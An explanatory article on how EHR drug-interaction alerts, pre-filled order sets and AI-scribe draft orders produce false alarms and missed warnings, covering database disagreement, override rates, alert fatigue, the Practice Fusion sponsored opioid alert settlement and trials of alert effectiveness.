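# Medication interaction alerts and pre-filled treatment plans in electronic health records: how they err and what clinician oversight can do

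## What do interaction alerts and pre-filled treatment plans do?

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that holds a patient's record and lets clinicians order drugs, tests and care. Most US hospitals and outpatient practices now place their orders on screen, according to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Paper orders were prone to error. In a classic study of hospital patients, the great majority of medication errors arose when a doctor wrote the order or someone else copied it out, and the causes included bad handwriting, ambiguous abbreviations and gaps in the doctor's knowledge.

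Typing orders solves the problem of illegible handwriting. To address gaps in knowledge, EHRs include clinical decision support (CDS), which is any software function that offers advice about a particular patient. Some of that advice comes after the clinician has made a choice, such as an alert that appears when a doctor orders a drug that is dangerous with another the patient already takes. Other functions fill in a dose, a batch of orders or an entire plan before the clinician has written any of it, and the clinician then edits the result or signs it unchanged.

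### One prescription, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. She has a urinary infection, and her doctor decides to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic sold as Bactrim.

In a drug–drug interaction, one drug changes the effect or safety of another. Here, the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin. *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a review of the research, describes two proposed mechanisms. The antibiotic inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that helps the body break down warfarin, and it disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the blood needs to clot. Among the studies in the review, Baillargeon and colleagues found that warfarin users aged 65 or older had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital admission for bleeding when they took this antibiotic. Fischer and colleagues compared it with amoxicillin and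 ampicillin, which have no significant observed interaction with warfarin, and found 2.8 times the odds of bleeding in the upper gut. Arnold's *Beers Criteria for Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults* includes the pair in its summary of the American Geriatrics Society's guidance on risky prescribing for older people.

Doctors may still have reason to combine the two. Sun Pharmaceutical Industries, which makes Bactrim, tells prescribers on the label to monitor the patient's prothrombin time and INR, which measure how slowly the blood clots. A careful doctor could choose another antibiotic, or keep Bactrim and order extra blood tests.

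Suppose the doctor doesn't think of the warfarin and picks the antibiotic from a list on the screen. The software fills in a dose, a route and a frequency as default values, which stand unless someone changes them. The drug reference site GlobalRPH lists the usual adult dosage for a urinary infection as one double-strength tablet every 12 hours for 10 to 14 days, so a hospital might well store that as its default. That dosage suits the usual adult, but if this patient's kidneys are weak, the doctor or some separate check has to catch the problem.

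To check for interactions, the software next reads the patient's lists of current medicines and allergies, pairs the new drug with each current medicine, and looks up every pair in a database of known interactions. For a match, the database returns a severity level and a warning text. In the United States, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for such software. Under ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (CPOE, or computerized provider order entry, means ordering on screen), the warning must appear automatically before anyone completes the order and acts on it.

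In its clarifications of that requirement, ONC expects checks only on structured data, meaning entries in coded fields, and only during ordering. If another clinic manages the patient's warfarin and mentions it only in a scanned letter, the software may have no entry to match. If a nurse adds the warfarin to the medication list the day after the doctor signs the antibiotic order, a certified system does not have to run the check again.

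The prescribing doctor does not write the interaction rules. Hospitals get them from different sources, so the same two drugs can set off an alert in one hospital and none in another. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, describes a database of about 5,000 active rules that came from commercial suppliers such as First DataBank and were reviewed and approved by a local committee. *Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals* describes a list of 360 drug pairs at Wan-Fang Hospital in Taipei, which the pharmacy committee compiled from the drugs in use there, its clinicians' suggestions and commercial references. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that the pharmacy department at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan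 entered by hand the warnings that manufacturers must print in their package inserts.

Even a match in the database produces an alert only if its severity reaches the hospital's threshold. The Taipei hospital used three levels: combinations to avoid altogether, combinations to avoid unless the benefit outweighs the risk, and mild ones where a different drug or dose would reduce the risk. Its committee left out most of the mild pairs so that doctors would not face too many alerts. ONC's criterion also calls for severity levels that only specific users or system administrators can adjust. A doctor who sees no alert cannot tell whether the pair was missing from the database or fell below the hospital's threshold.

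If prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole meets the threshold for an interruptive alert, the doctor must respond to the alert before continuing. The simulated system in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) allowed users either to remove the drug or to override the alert with a reason. Overriding an alert means going ahead with the order despite it. This can be the right decision, for example if the doctor has already arranged a blood test for the third day. A hospital can also make its most serious warnings hard stops, which the prescriber cannot dismiss alone.

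After the doctor signs the order, it goes to the pharmacy. According to PSNet, the pharmacist must check again for interactions and allergies before releasing the drug. In hospital, a nurse generally gives the drug, but at home the patient or a caregiver does, so for this woman the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop the error. The pharmacist's check is less independent if the pharmacy's software uses the same database as the doctor's, because an entry missing from that database is missing from both screens.

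### Order sets and templates

If the woman instead has a fever and is admitted to hospital, the doctor opens an order set, a stored group of orders for one condition or event that the doctor signs together. *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* describes an order set as a standardized list of tests, imaging and medication requests that count as evidence-based care for the condition. An order set for urinary infection might include a urine culture, kidney tests, fluids, a drug for the fever and an antibiotic with its box already ticked.

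The software can also suggest an order set. In the paediatric practices described in *Increasing Screening Rates for Comorbidities in Adolescents with Elevated Body Mass Index*, it suggests an obesity order set when high body mass index is entered on a child's problem list, and the set's contents change with the child's age and body mass index. A treatment plan template, which may be stored or generated, adds text to the orders. The software fills it in for the particular patient, so the doctor might find a paragraph on the infection, a length of treatment and a line about continuing the patient's home medicines.

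Clinicians wrote most of the content of these alerts and plans long before the patient arrived, and for a typical case. For a Belgian trial, *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering*, the developers adapted guidelines from the Flemish College of Family Physicians to the laboratories' ways of working. ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support SAFER Guide*, a self-assessment for health organisations, recommends that the practising staff most affected by the functions develop and approve them. That approval is the first point at which a person can stop an error, and it matters because a wrong dose in a stored plan is ordered for every patient whose doctor doesn't change it.

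Clinicians can also correct a pre-filled plan before signing it. In the Belgian system, the family doctor could change or delete any of the proposed tests, or add others, before confirming the order. The doctor treating the woman on warfarin can likewise untick the antibiotic, but first has to notice that it is the one unsuitable item on the list.

Local policy determines whether an interaction alert would help her at that moment. The expert panel in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* heard a suggestion to suppress interaction alerts for drugs inside order sets, on the grounds that physicians had already agreed those drugs were appropriate. This argument is reasonable when both drugs belong to the set, but weak when the interaction is with warfarin the patient was already taking. The committee judged the antibiotic suitable for urinary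 infections, and that judgement does not extend to every such patient who also takes warfarin.

After the signature the path is the same as before, through the pharmacist to the nurse.

### Notes and orders from a language model

On the third route, an AI scribe drafts the plan from a recording of the visit, so nobody has stored it in advance. The scribe uses a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. It drafts the clinical note, and newer versions draft the orders as well. Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking* reports that more than 4,000 physicians and other practitioners there have begun to use a scribe that records the visit through a phone app, with the patient's consent, and puts a structured note into the EHR. Epic, a large EHR company, released its own scribe in February 2026, which also prepares orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's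 *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.

These are queued orders, which the software prepares but which take effect only when a clinician signs them. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes them as waiting for the clinician "to verify, edit as needed, and sign". Microsoft's *Manage orders*, a help page for the company's Dragon Copilot scribe, describes the steps from speech to order. The doctor says aloud that she is starting the patient on Bactrim twice a day. The model uses the transcript to write a suggested order in a notation that suits the EHR's search function. If the hospital has switched on the link between the two systems, the EHR matches the suggestion to one or more of its own order options and lists them. The list could include both the single-strength and the double-strength tablet. The doctor picks one and places the order. Errors can occur when her spoken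 words are converted into a line of text and when that text is converted into a coded order.

The model wrote the text from the doctor's intention, and no committee has seen it, unlike an order set. The clinician who signs it is normally the first person to read it and the main safeguard against mistakes. The same checks then apply as on the other routes. Once she places the order in the EHR, the ordinary interaction check can still run if the warfarin is on the coded medication list, and the pharmacist still has to release the drug.

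### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

An ordinary interaction alert comes from fixed rules. *On the alert*, a European workshop report, describes a knowledge database and algorithms that generate alerts during prescribing. Someone wrote each rule, and the same inputs always give the same result. When an alert is wrong, a pharmacist can usually trace the fault to a database entry, a threshold or an item on the patient's list. Order sets and default values are just as fixed, because the software retrieves content that someone chose in advance.

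Developers train a statistical model on the records of past patients instead of writing out its answers. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions fit what happened to those patients. For a new patient, the model returns a number, such as the estimated probability of a serious bleed, and the hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. People choose the data and the outcome to predict, but nobody writes down why one patient scores 12% and another 4%. Such models are typically weakest on patients who differ from those in the training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a usually reliable model may go on making confident but wrong predictions for these patients, with no sign to the clinician that anything has changed.

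Language models also learn from data, but they produce text. The model writes a note piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of everything before it, and the same recording can yield different wording on different runs. A likely continuation may be false, so the note can contain a confabulation, a fluent statement with no basis, such as an allergy the patient never mentioned. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, warns that users easily overlook confabulations because people tend to defer to automated aids.

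A single screen may combine all of these, with a queued order from a language model, a default dose from a stored table and an alert from a rule. Clinicians in the United States may soon find it harder to learn which is which. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026, cuts back the office's certification programme, which is voluntary for developers. The rule leaves the criterion for interaction checks unchanged. However, it drops all the requirements for "source attributes", the details about where a piece of decision support comes from, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals that want those details will have to ask for them in their contracts.

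### False alarms, misses and the human errors that follow

A check errs when it flags a safe order (a false alarm, or false positive) or fails to flag a dangerous one (a miss, or false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe orders it leaves unflagged.

A doctor can't judge from sensitivity and specificity alone how far to trust an alert. She needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that identify a real problem, which depends heavily on how rare real problems are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 orders contain a dangerous combination. The check flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe orders, so its specificity is 90% too. Of the 116 alerts doctors see, only 18, or about 16%, identify a real danger. Raising the severity threshold would remove many of the 98 false alarms but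 might remove some of the 18 real alerts.

Lyell and colleagues call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error when a person follows the software's incorrect advice. Their experiment, one of several on automation bias (relying on a system's output in place of one's own search for information), deliberately produced both. Participants made an omission error if they prescribed a dangerous drug when no alert appeared, and a commission error if they left out a safe and necessary drug after a false alert.

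Pre-filled plans can lead to the same two mistakes. The doctor who signs for the pre-ticked antibiotic without thinking of the warfarin makes a commission error. If she keeps the antibiotic deliberately but forgets the extra clotting test because the order set has no line for it, she makes an omission error. Writers on patient safety also use "commission" more loosely for any wrong action and "omission" for any failure to act, whether or not software played a part. PSNet, for instance, counts a forgotten order for clot prevention after a joint replacement as an error of omission.

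A doctor who overrides a correct alert does not fit the narrower definitions well, because the software had flagged the problem. Lyell and colleagues still scored such cases as omission errors, because the participant had let a dangerous drug through.

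## Why do rule-based interaction alerts fire wrongly or stay silent?

A rule can break after a software update, but it can also give a wrong result while running as its makers intended. For example, the check that should catch trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole prescribed with warfarin depends on the database, the severity rating and the medication list, any of which can be wrong.

### Databases that disagree

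*Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) examined First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum. Of the 8.6 million drug pairs they listed in total, 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three. On the same set of prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A hospital that switched from First DataBank to Micromedex and displayed every alert would therefore show its doctors almost six times as many warnings for the same patients.

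The databases disagreed less about severity. Their ratings matched more often than not, especially for contraindicated pairs, which patients should not take together.

*Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared Micromedex with two national references, the British National Formulary (BNF) and the French medicines agency's Thesaurus. Fewer than 6% of the 121,351 drug pairs appeared in all three, partly because the BNF and the Thesaurus cover only drugs licensed in their own countries. But even among drugs that all three sources covered, only 16% of pairs appeared in all three.

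Some of the gaps were important. Micromedex did not list an interaction between the antifungal voriconazole and tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, although voriconazole raises the body's exposure to tadalafil. The BNF did not list an interaction between the antidepressant bupropion and the stimulant methylphenidate, although both make seizures more likely. A rule built on a source with such a gap always misses that interaction.

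A low severity rating can have the same effect as a missing entry. The French Thesaurus gave its lowest rating to the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol, which the BNF rated severe and Micromedex rated major. Paroxetine reduces the active form of tramadol in the blood, and the two together increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. A hospital that used the French rating and displayed only higher-level alerts would have missed this interaction. The agency raised the rating in 2020.

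Databases disagree similarly about anticoagulants such as warfarin. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, a comparison of three databases used in Switzerland, found 2,496 interacting pairs, of which 13.2% were in all three databases and 63.8% in only one. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 61% of 107 pairs as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 110 pairs that one database rated mild and another rated severe. These comparisons don't show which database is right.

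### The search for a short list

Several expert groups have tried to agree on the few drug pairs that every system should flag. An early US partnership chose 25 pairs among drugs that community pharmacies dispense, according to *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*. ONC later sponsored a longer list, which *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* puts at 360 pairs involving 86 drugs. The same paper reports that the panel weighed severity, consequences, risk factors and the availability of other treatments. ONC also has a list of pairs that do not need an interruptive alert, according to *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content*.

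All three databases that Fung and colleagues compared covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that ONC's high-priority list would generate, but hospitals still failed to show many of them. In *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) entered simulated orders in 19 systems at 13 US sites. Only 69% of the high-priority pairs they tested produced alerts. One pair set off an alert in 4 of 15 systems and another in 14 of 15. Results also differed between systems from the same EHR vendor.

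Gaps in the databases are therefore unlikely to explain most of the missing alerts. Local decisions about which alerts to switch on are a more likely cause, although the sites were a convenience sample and may have changed their settings since.

A single list of interactions may also suit some wards badly. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, senior clinical pharmacists reviewed 88 drug pairs from a German database of pharmacists' interventions in intensive care and agreed that 65 were clinically relevant there. About a quarter of the pairs were left out, although all of them had already led a pharmacist to intervene.

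### Rules that look only at the pair

How dangerous a listed drug pair is often depends on the dose, the form of the drug or the patient. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, report that most systems trigger alerts based on the drug combination, with little or no regard for these details.

Statins lower cholesterol but can damage muscle when another drug raises their level in the blood, so the dose matters. The expert review *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes a study by Seidling and colleagues of 73 high-risk statin combinations. More than half of the alerts were false alarms because the software ignored the dose limit for the combination.

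An interaction can also depend on a drug's form or route. Capsules of the antifungal itraconazole interact with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The solution does not, so an alert on it is a false alarm. Timolol, a beta-blocker, comes as tablets and as eye drops. The drops deliver a much smaller dose, so a warning meant for the tablets is more likely to be a false alarm when the patient uses the drops. The rules that Chou and colleagues wrote for beta-blockers check which form the patient uses.

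Timing can cause both false alarms and missed alerts. Quinolone antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin bind to the calcium or iron in supplements, so the body absorbs less of the antibiotic. Patients can avoid this by taking the antibiotic and the supplement hours apart, and an alert for someone who already does so is a false alarm. Rules can also miss problems that begin when a drug is stopped. If a patient takes clonidine and propranolol for high blood pressure, stopping the clonidine can make the pressure rise, but an ordinary rule checks only new orders. The suppliers on the expert panel said in 2013 that they could not provide alerts for this situation, but Chou and colleagues later wrote a rule that looks for clonidine withdrawal.

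Taking potassium tablets with spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, can raise blood potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The risk is greater for patients with weak kidneys, which clear the excess slowly. A rule that ignores kidney function and blood potassium gives a false alarm for a patient with healthy kidneys and low potassium. If the hospital switches the rule off because staff are tired of false alarms, clinicians will get no warning when a patient with kidney failure is prescribed both drugs.

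Muylle and colleagues, cited by Chou and colleagues, limited alerts about potassium-raising drug combinations to patients with a recent potassium level of at least 5 mmol/L. Interruptive alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant effect on the rate of high potassium.

Judging whether an alert is false is harder when the doctor has already arranged monitoring. If the woman on warfarin has a clotting test booked for the third day, the alert adds nothing to her doctor's plan. But the expert panel held that monitoring does not change the significance of an interaction. It wanted the alert text to include monitoring advice, but did not want that advice to affect the severity rating. Such advice is often missing. The panel's review cites research by Hines and Warholak in which more than 35% of pharmacy systems offered no strategy for managing an interaction.

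Rules for an entire class of drugs also cause false alarms. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, but rosuvastatin hardly depends on that enzyme, so a rule that warns against taking clarithromycin with any statin fires wrongly for rosuvastatin.

To test better rules, Chou and colleagues wrote a decision tree for each of eight drug combinations whose alerts had each been overridden more than 1,000 times in three months at an Arizona hospital. For the antidepressant citalopram with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the tree uses the citalopram dose and the patient's age, sex, potassium level, electrocardiogram and illnesses. In the records of 24,599 patients, the eight rules could have cut interruptive alerts by more than half overall and removed nearly all of them for two of the combinations. Because the test used past records, it can't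 show whether doctors would have prescribed as safely without the removed alerts.

Such rules are hard to adopt widely. Suppliers told the expert panel that they do not control how each EHR stores laboratory results, and that clinicians define terms such as "renal failure" differently. Chou and colleagues had to leave out one branch of the rule for adrenaline with beta-blockers. It depended on whether the doctor was using adrenaline for dentistry, dermatology or plastic surgery, and their data model did not link a drug directly to the reason for giving it.

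### Medication lists and free text

Even a rule that considers all these details depends on what staff have entered. Chou and colleagues treated two drugs as taken together when their start and stop dates overlapped. This is sensible, but a drug with no stop date stays listed as current after the patient has finished it. Suppose a patient finished a week of the antifungal fluconazole in March and the record still lists it in June. A new order for warfarin then sets off a false alarm. If a patient buys aspirin at a supermarket and never mentions it, the record contains no aspirin, so the software misses the interaction when the doctor prescribes warfarin.

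Free text can cause missed alerts even when a clinician has asked all the right questions. A nurse might type into the visit note that a woman takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can make contraceptive pills less effective. A rule that checks only coded fields won't trigger an alert when the doctor prescribes the pill. The doctor may reasonably assume that the software has checked the herb, since it is in the record.

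### Ratings that protect the supplier

A database supplier that leaves out a dangerous drug pair may face a lawsuit if a patient is harmed, but an unnecessary warning carries little legal risk. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial databases may include too many interactions for this reason. They did not investigate the suppliers' motives, and liability can't fully explain the differences between databases. Micromedex and Lexicomp are both commercial products, yet Micromedex rated almost four times as many of the anticoagulant pairs as major.

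Product labels add to the problem. The expert panel's review describes them as often over-inclusive, but suppliers said they had to rely on the labels when research was scarce.

A cautious severity rating can cause false alarms, as with anti-inflammatory painkillers and thiazide diuretics. Micromedex rates the combination as major because it can cause acute kidney failure, and the BNF rates it as severe, but the Thesaurus lists it as needing only precautions. For a healthy patient who needs ibuprofen for two days, a major alert is probably a false alarm. A hospital could hide such alerts by showing only contraindicated pairs, the top level in Micromedex. But this would also hide the warranted alert for paroxetine with tramadol, which Micromedex also rates as major.

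Some warnings are wrong. Health Data Management's *Survey* reports that one-third of 118 responding members of the American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology believed their prescribing software had given them incorrect warnings, some of which contradicted the drug's federally approved label. Most respondents had no way to report an error through the system. The survey was small and relied on specialists' own accounts, so it gives a poor estimate of how often such errors occur. It suggests, however, that a doctor who knows less about psychiatric drugs could follow a wrong warning without realizing it.

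### A prompt that a drug company paid for

Whoever controls an alert's content can also introduce an error deliberately. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, generally gave practices its EHR for free and earned money partly from drug companies that paid for alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes one such deal with "Pharma Co. X", a maker of extended-release opioids. Reuters identified the maker as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

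The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped the idea. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could "influence provider behavior". Its staff estimated that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The drug company agreed to pay nearly $1 million. The contract stated that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines.

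The drug company's marketing staff then helped design the alert. One of them asked for an option to record the start of an extended-release opioid. A Practice Fusion sales employee with no medical training in pain treatment added extended-release opioids to the draft, and the company's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline advising clinicians who prescribed opioids for chronic pain to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read it but did not build its advice into the alert.

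The program went live in July 2016. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score, complete a longer pain questionnaire, and then create a follow-up plan. A drop-down menu for the treatment plan listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist, without indicating which was preferable. The menu could appear for patients who had never taken an opioid or whose pain was not severe. The designers had an article that named the combination of opioids and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, as an overdose risk, but the alert did not address it. The alert therefore promoted a dangerous drug to unsuitable patients and omitted a known drug interaction, although the software worked as designed.

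Practice Fusion's alert appeared about 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The alert may not explain the whole difference, because doctors with more patients in pain may have both seen it more often and prescribed more opioids anyway. The company did tell its sponsor in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch.

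Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil part of the settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but those claims remain allegations. The criminal agreement required an independent organization to approve any future sponsored alert. In August 2021, prosecutors warned the company that it might be in breach because the organization had resigned and the company had not replaced it, according to a letter from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont. The two sides later resolved the matter.

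### One thousand orders

Even accurate content and carefully written rules would produce many false alarms, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, half as many as in the earlier example, and sensitivity and specificity are again 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All orders | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

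Of the 108 alerts, 9 are for dangerous orders, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. A doctor who dismisses every alert is right about 92% of the time and saves a little effort with each dismissal. She will therefore learn to dismiss alerts, even though an order with an alert is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as the average order.

On average, trusting the absence of an alert looks even safer. Only 1 of the 892 orders without an alert is dangerous, so the doctor could go for months without seeing one. But if a patient's warfarin is missing from the coded list, she can't judge the risk of an interaction with it from the absence of an alert.

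Each habit is reasonable given what the doctor sees, but together they let through all ten dangerous orders. Better specificity would give her a reason to read the alerts. If the check flagged 1% of safe orders instead of 10%, there would be about 10 false alerts to 9 true ones.

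## Why are most alerts overridden, and do they protect patients?

Clinicians override most interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found an average override rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 85% to 95%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimated the rate at 79.8%, with an interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. It reviewed 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts.

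Neither average is a good guide to any one hospital. The individual rates in the preprint ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the I² statistic was 100%, an estimate that all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

Some of the variation in override rates is between wards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, includes one by Ahn and colleagues in which doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Databases and severity thresholds probably affect override rates too. However, the 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates were high even after adjustments had substantially reduced the number of alerts.

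Researchers may also count the same response to an alert differently. Suppose the doctor treating the woman on warfarin sees the alert, keeps the Bactrim and orders an extra clotting test. One study could count this as an override because the order went ahead, and another as an acceptance because the doctor followed the advice to monitor.

### Right and wrong overrides

High override rates would do no harm if clinicians overrode only false alarms. Researchers check whether they do by reading patients' charts and comparing the clinician's reasons with guidelines. The 2020 review reports that between 0% and 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate, although the highest figure in its table of studies is 84%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides being inappropriate.

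This variation in how many overrides are appropriate matters more for patients than whether doctors override 80% or 90% of alerts. If doctors override 80 of 100 alerts and 84% of those overrides are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss about 13 warnings. If only 12% are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss about 70. Both percentages come from studies in the 2020 review. Wong and colleagues found 84% in intensive care, and Nanji and colleagues found 12% in outpatient practices.

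Differences in patients and drugs may explain part of the gap, but the researchers' standards probably explain some of it too. Rehr's and Wong's teams both studied intensive care in the second half of 2016, but Rehr's judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate, while Wong's judged 82% appropriate.

Each research team wrote its own criteria. Within teams, reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but two reviewers would also agree if they both accepted a promise to monitor without checking whether the test was done.

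Inappropriate overrides appear to hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events (harm to a patient from using a drug), and the review reports an increase with inappropriate overrides in all five. These studies were observational and covered several kinds of alert, so they can't show how much of the harm clinicians would have prevented by responding differently to interaction alerts.

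### What the recorded reasons show

Many systems ask the clinician to pick an override reason from a list. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected these lists from 10 US sites and found 177 different reasons. One site offered three and another offered 100. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions.

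Three categories of reasons accounted for 78% of overrides: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk". A doctor who selects "will monitor" for warfarin with Bactrim still has to order the clotting test, usually as a separate step. If a phone call interrupts her before she orders it, the record will show that she planned to monitor the patient, but there will be no test.

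It is also hard to tell from the reason what she was thinking. She may have weighed the bleeding risk and planned the test, or just clicked whatever would close the window fastest. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that common reasons such as "will monitor" offer limited insight into alert fatigue. A hospital could learn more by checking how many of these overrides were followed by a test within a few days.

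When overriding an alert, a doctor might give the reason that another clinician will handle the interaction. But Wright and colleagues point out that other users often can't see the reason, so the other clinician may never learn of it.

More specific reasons for overriding alerts can help a hospital fix them. In the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians wrote that the medication list was out of date, that the drug's route made the interaction unlikely, or that the computer had misread the prescription. If dozens of doctors give the same explanation for the same drug pair, a pharmacist has good reason to check the rule.

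### Why alert fatigue is hard to measure

Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses after exposure to many alerts, especially irrelevant ones, but hardly anyone has measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, gave an explicit criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and 10 the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

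Neither the number of alerts nor the override rate is a good measure of alert fatigue. Many alerts may cause fatigue, but some doctors may read a hundred a day with care. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts may be right each time, or may have distrusted the system since it was introduced.

Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert, because clinicians who were too tired of alerts to read them would override every type at a similar rate. In Nanji's outpatient study, doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts and 85% of formulary alerts, which suggest a preferred drug from an approved list. Yet interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides. The doctors may have been reading the alerts but underestimating the danger of interactions, perhaps because the alerts described it badly.

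The two explanations suggest different remedies. Fewer and more specific alerts could reduce fatigue. But if the doctors were underestimating the danger, stating its severity more clearly would probably help more, and removing alerts could hide warnings that patients need.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other causes. For example, a fall from 70% in the first three months to 45% a year later could indicate fatigue if the hospital can rule out other explanations, such as a busy winter or an influx of new staff.

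The proposal is difficult to put into practice because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, and research teams disagree widely about that. A hospital that switched on its alerts ten years ago may also have no baseline for comparison. Ray and colleagues describe their measure as hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

### Trials of interaction alerts

Even if clinicians override most alerts, the few they heed could prevent enough harm to justify the time alerts take. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for studies from 1990 through 2024 that compared interaction checking with similar care without it. They accepted randomized trials and prospective cohort studies, which follow groups of patients forward in time. Only seven trials and one cohort study qualified, with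 43,413 patients in total.

The main results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event with and without alerts. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Targeted adverse drug interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

Alerts had a modest effect on prescribing. If doctors would have changed 10% of dangerous orders without an alert, an odds ratio of 2.08 means they would change about 19% with one. But the interval is wide, ranging from almost no difference to doctors changing about 32% of the orders.

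The best estimate from the eight studies is that alerts slightly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, but the reduction was not statistically significant. If 200 of 10,000 patients would suffer such an interaction without alerts, the confidence interval for the number with alerts runs from about 113 to about 266. The alerts could therefore prevent more than 40% of these interactions, prevent none, or even add some.

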